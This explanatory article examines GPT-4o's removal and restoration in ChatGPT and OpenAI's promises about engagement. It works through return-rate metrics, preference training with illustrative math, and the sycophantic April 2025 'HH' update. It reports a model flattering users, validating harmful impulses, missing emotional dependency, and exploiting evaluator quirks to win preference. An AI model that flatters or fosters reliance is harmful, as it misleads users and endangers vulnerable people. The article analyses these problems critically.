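# The return of GPT-4o and OpenAI's promise not to optimize ChatGPT for engagement

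## What were GPT-4o and GPT-5, and what happened when one replaced the other?

GPT-4o is an AI model that OpenAI released in May 2024. Until August 2025 it was the model most people used in ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, and many of them grew fond of its warm and often flattering manner. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was more reserved. Three days earlier, the company had said publicly that it does not measure ChatGPT's success by the time people spend on it. Users protested the replacement, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It permanently removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

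### The product and the models behind it

ChatGPT is a product that people use through a website or an app. A model is the trained neural network that generates replies to what users type. OpenAI can change which model ChatGPT uses, or retrain a model and keep its name. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch, all focused on personality and helpfulness. "GPT-4o" therefore refers to several versions, and two people who remember its character differently may both be right.

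The default model is the one that answers when a user hasn't chosen a model. Choosing one meant opening the model picker, a menu that by mid-2025 included GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called that menu a "very confusing mess", as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) observed in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that many people simply stayed with GPT-4o and missed a year of newer models. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so the default mattered a great deal. The default also makes GPT-4o's popularity hard to interpret, because someone who used it every day in July 2025 may have preferred it or may never have opened the menu.

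OpenAI's *Managing Billing Settings on ChatGPT Web and Platform* lists Go, Plus and Pro as the paid ChatGPT plans for individuals. There is also a Free plan, and organizations have separate plans. In August 2025, Plus was the cheapest premium subscription, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*. It cost $20 a month. Willison (2025) excerpted an interview in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled settling on that price.

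For most of GPT-4o's life, a ChatGPT subscription mainly bought more messages. OpenAI's launch post, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), put the model in the free tier and promised Plus subscribers up to five times as many messages. GPT-5 launched on similar terms, with free users switched to a smaller "mini" model once they reached their limit. But when OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, it limited the model to subscribers, though anyone had been able to use it for free before 7 August.

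Software developers can also use the models through the API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send text to a model and get a reply. OpenAI bills for this separately from ChatGPT. Another company's chat app can run on GPT-4o this way even if ChatGPT no longer offers it, so "retirement" below means removal from ChatGPT. Developers kept access to GPT-4o when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 and again in February 2026, although one chat version was due to leave the API in February 2026 too, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. OpenAI's published schedule for developers now lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for two remaining GPT-4o versions. GPT-5, which was supposed to supersede GPT-4o, is due to shut down earlier, on 11 December 2026.

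### A warm model and a cooler one

The "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni". OpenAI had trained a single network on text, images and sound, whereas the older voice feature chained three models together and lost the speaker's tone. GPT-4o could answer speech in about a third of a second on average, against 5.4 seconds for the older feature with GPT-4. In English text it roughly matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. Little in the launch post suggested that people would one day grieve for the text model, which is the one they lost. ChatGPT's voice feature runs on a related but different model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

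Much of GPT-4o's personality came from deliberate work. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a team called Model Behavior that was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Over several years, the team changed the chatbot's voice from cautious and robotic to that of a warm, empathetic friend. Updates in early 2025 went further. The chatbot began telling users that it understood them and that their ideas were brilliant, and usage rose. An April update went so far in this direction that OpenAI withdrew it within days and went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which was still warm.

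GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in construction as well as in tone. The name covers several models, some fast and cheap to run, others slower and more capable. Software called a router sends each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons before it answers. The choice depends on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the request, whether it needs tools such as web search, and explicit instructions like "think hard about this". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the company keeps training the router on records of when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. The router was meant to save people from having to choose a model, but it also meant that users who had learned the habits of one model could no longer be sure which one was answering.

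OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emojis. It reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% in a targeted test. OpenAI wrote the test prompts to draw out flattery, so the figures are not rates for ordinary conversation, but they do show a clear drop. In the same post, published the day it withdrew GPT-4o, OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction.

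OpenAI removed GPT-4o from consumer accounts without a notice period. As each account received GPT-5, it lost the older models, and old GPT-4o chats opened in the new system. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* described the loss as professional for some people, whose workflows broke, and personal for others. On 8 August Altman said Plus subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August it was in the model picker for every paying user.

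### Terms for the replies and for the metrics

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when a user of the April update jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. In its account of that update, OpenAI counted validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions as sycophancy, along with flattery.

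Emotional validation means replies that affirm a person's feelings or self-image. If a woman writes that she has cried for a week over her dead dog and feels ridiculous, a reply that grief for a pet is normal validates her and is also true. If a man writes that he will never speak to his sister again because her birthday card came late, a reply applauding his self-respect validates him too, but it is sycophantic because it affirms him at the expense of his welfare. The distinction matters for GPT-4o because a user who says "it understood me" could be describing either kind of reply. Another worry is emotional reliance, an attachment to a chatbot strong enough to displace other relationships, activities or sources of support, as when someone keeps canceling dinner with friends to go on chatting.

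Engagement is the umbrella word for how much and how often people use a product. It covers several measures that can move apart, and three of them come up repeatedly in this case:

- **Time spent** is the minutes or hours a person uses the product over some period. A student who rewrites an essay with ChatGPT for three hours one Sunday adds 180 minutes to the month.
- **Return rate**, also called retention, is the share of users who come back within a day, a week or a month. If ten people try ChatGPT on Monday and four of them open it again on Tuesday, the one-day return rate is 40%.
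- **Daily active users** is the number of different people who use the product on a given day. A cook who asks for a recipe substitution at noon and another at six counts once.

If that cook comes back every evening for a month, two minutes at a time, the total is 60 minutes, a third of the student's. But the cook counts as a daily active user on thirty days and the student on one. A company would therefore want more users like the student if it cared only about time spent, but more like the cook if it cared about return rate. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the statement of 4 August, OpenAI said that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

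The average number of daily users equals the number of weekly users times the average number of days a week each one visits, divided by seven. With 700 million weekly users and a hypothetical average of two days, that comes to 200 million daily users. If the average rose to 2.1 days, there would be 210 million, a 5% increase, even with no new users and nobody staying longer per visit. So a company can leave time spent out of its goals and still have strong reasons to make people want to return to its chatbot.

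### The sequence of events

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, after GPT-4o's reinstatement, Turley declared a "Code Orange" with a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. In December Altman followed with a "code red". He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), and put other work on hold. Advertising was one of the delayed projects, as Nusca (2025) noted in *What OpenAI's 'code red' will accomplish*. The delay suggests that OpenAI was not simply pursuing the nearest revenue, though a more popular ChatGPT would presumably be worth more to advertisers later.

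OpenAI later retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that some subscribers had preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth", but said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could still use GPT-4o until 3 April 2026 in custom GPTs, the tailored chatbots that customers build within ChatGPT.

The most recent entry in the table, Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), describes lawsuits under state consumer protection laws. The claims extend well beyond any one model's tone, ranging from dangerous medical advice to AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. The allegations relevant to GPT-4o's manner are that chatbots pretend to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people and teenagers, and that OpenAI undermined safety in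 pursuit of profit. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to do so.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24–28 April 2025 | OpenAI releases a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then starts to roll it back | OpenAI |
| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI states that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks | OpenAI |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 and removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | OpenAI |
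| 8–12 August 2025 | Reinstatement: OpenAI restores GPT-4o, first to Plus and then to all paid plans | Willison |
| October 2025 | Turley declares a "Code Orange" | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| 1 December 2025 | Altman declares a "code red" | Bloomberg |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| 13 February 2026 | Retirement: GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, apart from custom GPTs on organizations' plans | OpenAI |
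| 14 October 2026 | Eight US states sue OpenAI | Fortune |

Does restoring a model that many users loved because it validated them contradict OpenAI's promise not to judge ChatGPT by the time people spend on it? What in the company's metrics, decisions or finances would be evidence for or against this?

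## What exactly has OpenAI promised not to optimize for?

OpenAI has made two main promises about engagement. In August 2025 it said it doesn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks. In January 2026, as it prepared to introduce advertising, it said it doesn't optimize for time spent. Neither promise covers how often people come back, which OpenAI openly treats as a sign that ChatGPT is working. Restoring a well-loved model would not break either promise merely because it brought people back more often, but it could still conflict with what the company said about emotional dependency.

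### The statement of 4 August 2025

OpenAI wrote near the top of the August statement, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention." It said that "instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks", it would "care more" about whether people leave having done what they came for. The wording is slightly ambiguous, because "instead of" suggests that time spent plays no part in judging success, while "care more" suggests that it plays a smaller part. Either way, OpenAI did not promise to stop recording time spent. It evidently tracks session length, because it announced reminders during long sessions in the same post.

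OpenAI does pay attention to "whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly", because it says this shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It also hopes that people who find ChatGPT helpful will "subscribe for the long haul", and offered this as a reason to think its goals match those of its users.

OpenAI said it cares most about whether users get what they came for, which is the hardest measure to observe. Software can count visits and minutes, but the company usually has to infer whether a visit helped. If a conversation about a broken dishwasher stops after two messages, the user may have fixed the machine or given up. OpenAI didn't explain how it tells these apart. It did say it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, so that it wouldn't rely only on whether people liked an answer in the moment. The most concrete measure of success it had publicly endorsed was still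 whether users come back.

"Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked", OpenAI added. This is true for errands like the one OpenAI gave as an example, booking a doctor's appointment through ChatGPT Agent while the user is elsewhere. But OpenAI also recommended ChatGPT as a sounding board for people who feel stuck, and those conversations have no natural end. Twenty minutes might help someone more than five would, or might leave them worse off than not talking at all. Because OpenAI said "often", it could also still count a long session as a success.

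The break reminders began the same day. During long sessions, a pop-up would ask whether it was a good time for a break, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI didn't say how many minutes would trigger it. The reminders are some evidence that OpenAI cared about more than time spent, since a company that cared only about minutes would have little reason to interrupt people, though social media apps have had similar prompts for years. Because the reminders are aimed at long sessions, someone who opens ChatGPT for five minutes, twenty times a day, might never see one.

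OpenAI's one admission about GPT-4o by name was that the model "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency" in what it called rare instances. Eight days later, every paying user could again select GPT-4o from the menu.

Some press coverage made the promise sound stronger than it was. The Tom's Guide headline *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* implies that the company had been doing so before, which OpenAI did not say. The article also attributes a sentence about not maximizing time to OpenAI's post, but the post doesn't contain that sentence. A copy of the post from 5 August 2025 has the same wording on attention, time spent and clicks, so the key passage seems not to have changed since publication.

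### What happens if a company selects by return rate

Suppose OpenAI tested three versions of ChatGPT on similar groups of users and got these hypothetical averages:

| Version | Minutes per day of use | Days of use per month | Total minutes per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| B | 15 | 18 | 270 |
| C | 25 | 18 | 450 |

If the company selected by time spent, it would choose C. If it selected by return rate, B and C would tie, because people use each of them on 18 days a month and A on only 10. With 1,000 users and a 30-day month, B or C would average 600 daily users, and A about 333. Moving everyone from A to B would cut time spent by 10%, while moving them from A to C would raise it by 50%, so selecting by return rate neither maximizes time spent nor limits it.

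The choice then depends on how the company breaks the tie. If it took seriously the idea that less time is often a sign of success, it would choose B, provided B's users got as much done. If it went by thumbs-up clicks, and people enjoyed C's warmer replies more, it would choose C. OpenAI could then truthfully say that nobody had looked at time spent, even though people would be spending 50% more time with ChatGPT than they did with A.

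The two measures also tend to rise together, since total time is the number of days multiplied by the average minutes per day. If a new version raises a user's number of days from 10 to 18, and the user had averaged 30 minutes a day, total time rises unless that average falls to 16 minutes and 40 seconds or less. A company that pushes hard to get users to return should probably expect them to spend more time as well, even if that isn't its goal.

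### Is a return visit a sign of usefulness?

There is a good case for OpenAI's view. People decide whether to return after they have had some chance to find out if the last answer was any good. A student might click thumbs-up when ChatGPT praises an essay on Monday, then get a poor grade on Thursday and have a reason to stay away. Padding a reply so that it takes ten minutes to read instead of two also doesn't in itself raise the return rate. And a dissatisfied user can easily try a rival chatbot.

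ChatGPT's retention pattern supports this view. In *Inside ChatGPT*, a podcast interview with Turley, Rachitsky says the product's retention curve "smiles", meaning that people leave, then come back months later and use it more. Someone who has been away for months has presumably lost the habit, so usefulness explains the return better than habit does, although curiosity about a new model might also explain it.

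The objection is that people also come back out of habit and dependence. A man might ask ChatGPT every evening whether his friends secretly dislike him. It reassures him, the worry returns, and he asks again the next day. Measured by return rate, he is an ideal user. If one conversation had given him the courage to talk to his friends, he might have had no reason to come back. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI regards emotional reliance as unhealthy, yet people who rely on ChatGPT in this way are likely to return often.

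Return rate also undercounts some of the best uses. One of OpenAI's examples in August was a person who wants to understand their lab results. If ChatGPT explains them well, that person may not need it again for a month. The person who wants help untangling their thoughts could be back the next night. A company that selected models by daily return would give more weight to the second kind of user, even if it had no particular interest in emotional conversations. Monthly return reduces this problem, since someone who comes back once a month for a real task counts as much as someone who can't stay away. OpenAI listed daily, weekly and monthly return together, without ranking them.

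For most people, coming back to ChatGPT is probably decent evidence that they find it useful. It is much weaker evidence for the minority who become dependent on a chatbot, and a warm, validating model raises the most concern for them. An average over hundreds of millions of users could easily hide this group.

### How the wording changed

Turley gave two interviews around the GPT-5 launch explaining why people should believe the August statement. He recorded the first, with Rachitsky, the day before the launch. According to the notes in *Nick Turley on ChatGPT* (2025), he quoted the maxim "Show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome" and argued that a subscription business has no incentive to increase the time users spend in the product, which helps it avoid sycophancy. He also said OpenAI now measures sycophancy with every model release.

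The second interview took place the following week, after users had protested the loss of GPT-4o. In Heath's *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, a podcast transcript from The Verge, Turley said OpenAI has no "particular incentive" to make people use ChatGPT for longer. He explained that ChatGPT is free and people who like it subscribe, adding, "There's no other angle there."

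The argument is sound but incomplete. A subscriber on a flat monthly price pays the same for one hour as for fifty, and the fifty hours cost OpenAI more in computing. But a subscription business also needs people to renew and free users to start paying. Turley recalled a figure of about 20 million subscribers, roughly 3% of the 700 million weekly users, and described the free users as a funnel. Someone who feels attached to a chatbot has a strong reason to keep paying for it, so OpenAI could benefit from making ChatGPT hard to give up even if it gains nothing from extra minutes of use. Turley, however, told Heath that when people call ChatGPT their "only and best friend", it feels like a "side effect" that the company should take seriously and study.

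In the same interview he declined to rule out advertising. Five months later, on 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads for US users on the Free and Go plans. Fidji Simo, then head of its applications business, set out five principles in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The last contains the company's strongest wording on engagement: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Promising not to optimize for time spent is broader than promising not to measure success by it, and the new wording drops both the softer "care more" and the reference to clicks.

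OpenAI's incentives had also changed. In August, Turley could argue that the company had nothing to gain from more of people's time. By January it planned to put ads at the bottom of answers, so more answers would mean more places to show them. Its promise that month therefore committed it to resisting an incentive that Turley had said did not exist. Four days later, a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) said this pledge "looks harder to maintain" than OpenAI's promise about personal data. The column took the pledge to mean that OpenAI won't instruct the model to drag out conversations and won't try to get people to look at ads for longer. That is a reasonable reading, but OpenAI's sentence is too short to confirm it.

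OpenAI makes similar commitments in the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The *Model Release Notes* date a new section called "No other objectives" to 12 September 2025. In the October version of the *Model Spec* (2025), this section forbids the model to pursue any goal that doesn't follow from its instructions, such as "revenue or upsell for OpenAI". Neither users nor developers can override the rule. The list of forbidden goals doesn't mention time or engagement, although OpenAI says the list is incomplete.

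OpenAI did mention time when it described the section in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published on 25 March 2026, as a commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" makes this narrower than the January promise. The qualification is sensible, since a programmer who spends six hours with ChatGPT on a difficult bug may be glad of the time. But it also makes the promise much harder to break, because somebody has to decide which time is beneficial, and a person who spends an evening hearing that their ideas are brilliant might well say that it did them good.

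OpenAI added in the same post that the Model Spec describes intended behavior, which current models don't fully match, and that it covers the model, not the whole product. Putting GPT-4o back in the menu was a product decision, so the "No other objectives" section would not have applied to it even if the section had existed in August.

The section of the Model Spec closest to the worries about GPT-4o is "Respect real-world ties", which OpenAI added on 27 October 2025, according to the release notes. It discourages language or behavior that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. The section doesn't mention time, but it addresses what a chatbot might displace in someone's life, which matters more than the length of a session. OpenAI has not promised to prevent attachment altogether. In February 2026 Simo predicted that emotional relationships with chatbots would become an "accepted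 thing", as MediaPost reported, and said the company aimed "to prevent the bad kind of attachments".

The January promise still appears to stand. In a 26 March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said that its ad principles were guiding the test, and on 7 May it added that it planned to extend the test to five more countries. In another post about expanding the ads, it said that it was "staying true to our principles". The release notes list a Model Spec update on 18 August 2026, mostly about teenagers and false premises, and their summary doesn't mention any change to the policy on time spent or engagement.

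### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"We do not optimize for time spent" could refer to how OpenAI trains models, how it chooses which version to release, what goals it sets for the business, or how the product affects people. The statement could be true in one of these senses and false in another.

| Claim | What would make it false | Did OpenAI make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent is not a training target | OpenAI trains a model to write replies that make sessions longer | Yes, though the March 2026 wording covers only "non-beneficial" time |
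| Time spent is not a release criterion | OpenAI releases one version over another because people spent longer with it | Only by implication |
| Time spent is not a business goal | Managers set a target for minutes per user | Yes, most directly in August 2025 |
| Longer use is not an effect of the product | People spend longer with ChatGPT because of the way it replies | No |

OpenAI hasn't spelled out whether its promise covers the choice of which version to release. A promise not to "optimize" for time spent normally would, and if time spent isn't a measure of success, it shouldn't decide that choice. The omission matters because a company can shape a model by selection as well as by training. It could train five candidates without any data on time spent, then release the one that people used longest. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update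 in April 2025, performance metrics outweighed the Model Behavior team's view that the model was too eager to keep the conversation going.

OpenAI never claimed that ChatGPT doesn't lead people to spend more time with it, and Turley's remark about side effects comes close to conceding that the product can have effects the company didn't want. For a small example, on 16 March 2026, two months after the January promise, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, the model for everyday chat, to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", according to the release notes. A line like that at the end of a reply invites another message. OpenAI didn't explain the cause. The phrasing may have come from training on replies that people preferred, without anyone at the company aiming for longer conversations. Reducing it was consistent with the promise, but until then it had the same effect on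 users whatever the cause.

OpenAI has made none of the four claims about return visits. It said in August 2025 that it pays attention to whether users return, and Turley's "Code Orange" memo that October made daily active users an explicit business goal. Using return rate to train models or choose between them also wouldn't break OpenAI's promises about time spent.

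## Which measurements shaped GPT-4o's training and release?

Two measurements did much to shape GPT-4o: which of two answers users picked, and how often they came back. OpenAI trained the model on those picks and considered both measurements when deciding which version to release. Both can favor a chatbot that people spend more time with, although neither measures time spent. This happened before OpenAI's statement of 4 August 2025, so it can't have broken it, but it shows how a company can end up with a flattering model without anyone asking for longer conversations.

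### How OpenAI came to count return visits

OpenAI started tracking ChatGPT's audience in early 2023, a few months after launch. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience measurement firm that OpenAI later bought. The firm tracked, among other things, how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley said this was "controversial at the time". OpenAI's researchers were used to judging their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, and some asked why it mattered whether anyone used ChatGPT.

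The question was fair for a research lab, but a company with a mass-market product can hardly avoid counting its users. The counts Turley mentioned are fairly ordinary, and they all measure how often people use ChatGPT. He didn't mention minutes per visit, although his list wasn't complete.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of people returning to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI. They don't attribute this to anyone in particular, but it fits what OpenAI has since said about return visits. The company describes its aim as "healthy engagement".

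### How users' choices train a model

To train a chat model, OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned from a large amount of text, then trains it on examples of ideal answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals. In May 2025, OpenAI said these included whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them.

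OpenAI got some of its evidence about what users like by sometimes showing them two ChatGPT answers to the same question and asking them to pick one. A Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reports that this happened millions of times a day. The article cites unnamed people involved in the training, who said that OpenAI's internal name for the approach was LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

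OpenAI hasn't published how LUPO worked. The standard method of preference training has three steps:

1. **Collect choices.** Users see answers a and b to the same prompt and pick one.
2. **Turn the choices into rewards.** Each answer gets a number, r, chosen so that the formula P(a beats b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))) matches the choices as closely as possible. Two answers with equal rewards should each win half the time. In practice a second neural network, called a reward model, learns to predict r for answers that nobody has compared.
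3. **Push the model toward high rewards.** Training makes high-reward answers more likely, but with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behavior. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the model move further.

Suppose users ask ChatGPT what it thinks of their short stories and choose between two answers. One calls the story brilliant, and the other says the ending doesn't work. If users pick the flattering answer 60% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

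Suppose also that the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, so the odds were 1 to 1. Solving the third step gives new odds equal to the old odds times exp(gap/β). With β = 0.1, that is exp(4.05), or roughly 58 to 1, so the model now flatters about 98% of the time.

The rule for the odds comes from a trade-off between reward and penalty. Let q be the old probability of flattery and p the new one. Training looks for the p that maximizes

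p × gap − β × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + gap/β, which is the same rule in logarithms.

The result depends heavily on β, as these figures for the same example show:

| Users who pick the flattering answer | Model flatters, β = 1 | Model flatters, β = 0.5 | Model flatters, β = 0.1 |
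|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With β = 1, the model reproduces the split among users. A weaker penalty exaggerates the split, so in the 98% case the 40% of users who would have picked the candid answer almost never get it. The model flatters nearly everyone, although no one in the example wanted that and most users only slightly preferred the flattering answer.

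These numbers are illustrative. OpenAI's actual settings and the share of its users who prefer flattery aren't public. A real reward model's score also depends on the prompt, so someone who asks for harsh criticism may still get it. OpenAI also combines users' preferences with other signals that can discourage flattery.

When a user picks one of two answers, the click also doesn't show whether they found it more accurate, easier to read or kinder. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy describes the danger as models that "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable" when their answers haven't improved, and a liking for praise is one such quirk.

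Still, OpenAI had good reasons to use this data. Someone who asks for a packing list for a week in Oslo knows what kind of trip it is, while a professional evaluator has to guess. OpenAI also says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can judge a packing list better than they can judge praise for their own short story.

### What user signals did for ChatGPT's numbers

According to Schechner and colleagues, training on user signals significantly raised engagement, measured by daily active users on internal dashboards. An unnamed person who had worked on the model told them the increase was "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump".

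The contrast with statistical significance makes sense because ChatGPT has so many users that even a small difference can be statistically significant. Suppose OpenAI gave two versions to a million people each, and 50% of one group came back the next day, against 50.2% of the other. The difference would be about 2.8 times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be chance, but few people would call it impressive. The person was evidently describing a much bigger difference, but the article gives no figure, and the description comes from one person.

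A later Journal article, republished by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, says OpenAI insiders credited GPT-4o with helping produce big jumps in daily active users in 2024 and 2025. The claim comes from people involved in training who had spoken to the Journal before, so it isn't independent confirmation. How much the model's manner contributed to those jumps is also unclear. GPT-4o's launch gave free users a more capable model, and OpenAI was working on ChatGPT's memory in the months before April 2025. Either could have brought people back more often.

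Schechner and colleagues report that prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of areas like science and reasoning. If those versions were more popular, people were probably responding to the model's manner. They may have liked its warmth or flattery, but it could also have been clearer explanations or a better sense of how long an answer should be.

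Reporting by The Information suggests why a product team might have found this attractive. Several OpenAI employees, also unnamed, said that improvements in the underlying model's intelligence no longer seemed to matter to most people using ChatGPT. One of them said that in earlier years usage had surged with every big upgrade. Perhaps ChatGPT could already answer most people's questions well. If so, results on a harder science test would be a poor predictor of whether people would come back, and their own picks would be a better one.

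Some staff had warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe. According to Schechner and colleagues, engineers kept using the signals in later updates because GPT-4o had been so successful with users. The article doesn't name these staff, and it's hard to tell how closely they anticipated what happened in April 2025 without knowing exactly what they predicted.

### How HH won its test

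For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then compared them in A/B tests on some of ChatGPT's users. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees, whom the article doesn't name, told the reporters that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

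An A/B test gives good evidence of whether a version makes people come back if the company assigns users to versions at random, because the groups then differ only in the version they get, apart from chance. But the test doesn't show why people return. HH might have helped them more, made them feel better about themselves, or both.

OpenAI's own account of the update is compatible with the employees' description. In it, OpenAI says that A/B tests of new models measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between side-by-side answers, and "usage patterns", a phrase it doesn't define. Those patterns would naturally include return rate, but they might also include session length, so the account doesn't rule out that OpenAI also looked at time spent.

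Before release, HH also had to pass through a "vibe check", OpenAI's term for having experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. According to one member of the Model Behavior team, the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

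OpenAI gives a milder account. It says that some expert testers felt the model's behavior was "slightly off", but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, where some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. The two accounts might both be accurate if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal test, and OpenAI does say that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The mistake is easier to understand if testers only had a vague sense that something was wrong than if the team correctly identified the problem and OpenAI overruled it.

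OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it went ahead because of the positive signals from users who had tried the model. It said this was the wrong call. OpenAI's own account is enough to establish, without anonymous sources, that results from users outweighed the doubts of staff whose job was to judge the model's behavior.

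How much return rate influenced the decision is less certain. HH won on preference as well as on daily return, so OpenAI might have released it even if it hadn't brought people back more often. The employees' account supports the claim that return rate counted in HH's favor, but not that it was decisive.

The doubters also had no measurements to support them, because OpenAI's deployment process included no test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. If a test had shown, for example, that HH endorsed bad business plans twice as often as the previous version, OpenAI would have found it harder to dismiss the problem as a matter of taste.

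OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality".

### Why HH flattered more than earlier versions

By the following Monday, teams had gathered at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to find out what had gone wrong. They concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

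According to OpenAI's published explanation, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It thought several changes might have contributed, though each had looked beneficial by itself. It also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

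Unlike the picks in LUPO, a thumbs-up is a rating of one answer, given without seeing an alternative, so the formula for pairs doesn't apply to it directly. But both kinds of data can be biased toward answers that please people.

A modest change in weights can have a large effect. In another invented example, the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a candid one, while the user signal scores it 0.405 higher. If the user signal makes up 20% of the total, the combined gap is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.405, or about −0.079. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the model flatters about 31% of the time. If the user signal's share rises to 40%, the gap becomes about +0.042 and the model flatters about 60% of the time, even though both signals score the answers as before. This shows how adding one more source of feedback could tip a model that had seemed acceptable into flattering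 users more often than not.

### Why neither step needs a target for time spent

OpenAI could have trained and released HH in the same way even if it had deleted all its data on session length in early 2025. Preference training requires only a prompt, two answers and a person's choice between them. Choosing a release by return rate requires only a record of which version each user had and whether that user came back.

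A model produced this way may still hold people's attention. According to the Model Behavior team member, HH did too much to keep conversations going, perhaps because users had picked answers that ended with an attentive offer of more help. So the promise not to measure success by time spent would not, by itself, have prevented the April release.

A company can also train on users' preferences without selecting models by return rate, or the reverse. If it stopped training on users' clicks but still released whichever candidate brought the most people back, a candidate that happened to be warmer could win. If it ignored return rate but kept training heavily on clicks, all its candidates might be flattering, and its choice among them wouldn't matter much. With HH, the training made the model more sycophantic, and the A/B test then counted in its favor.

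OpenAI did have one measurement that gave it reason to be careful about treating more use as success. In March 2025, it published research with MIT in which the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers suggested nudging people to take breaks during very long sessions, but weren't sure how hard to push the product team. Three employees said that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI dropped the idea for months, then introduced the reminders on the day of the August statement.

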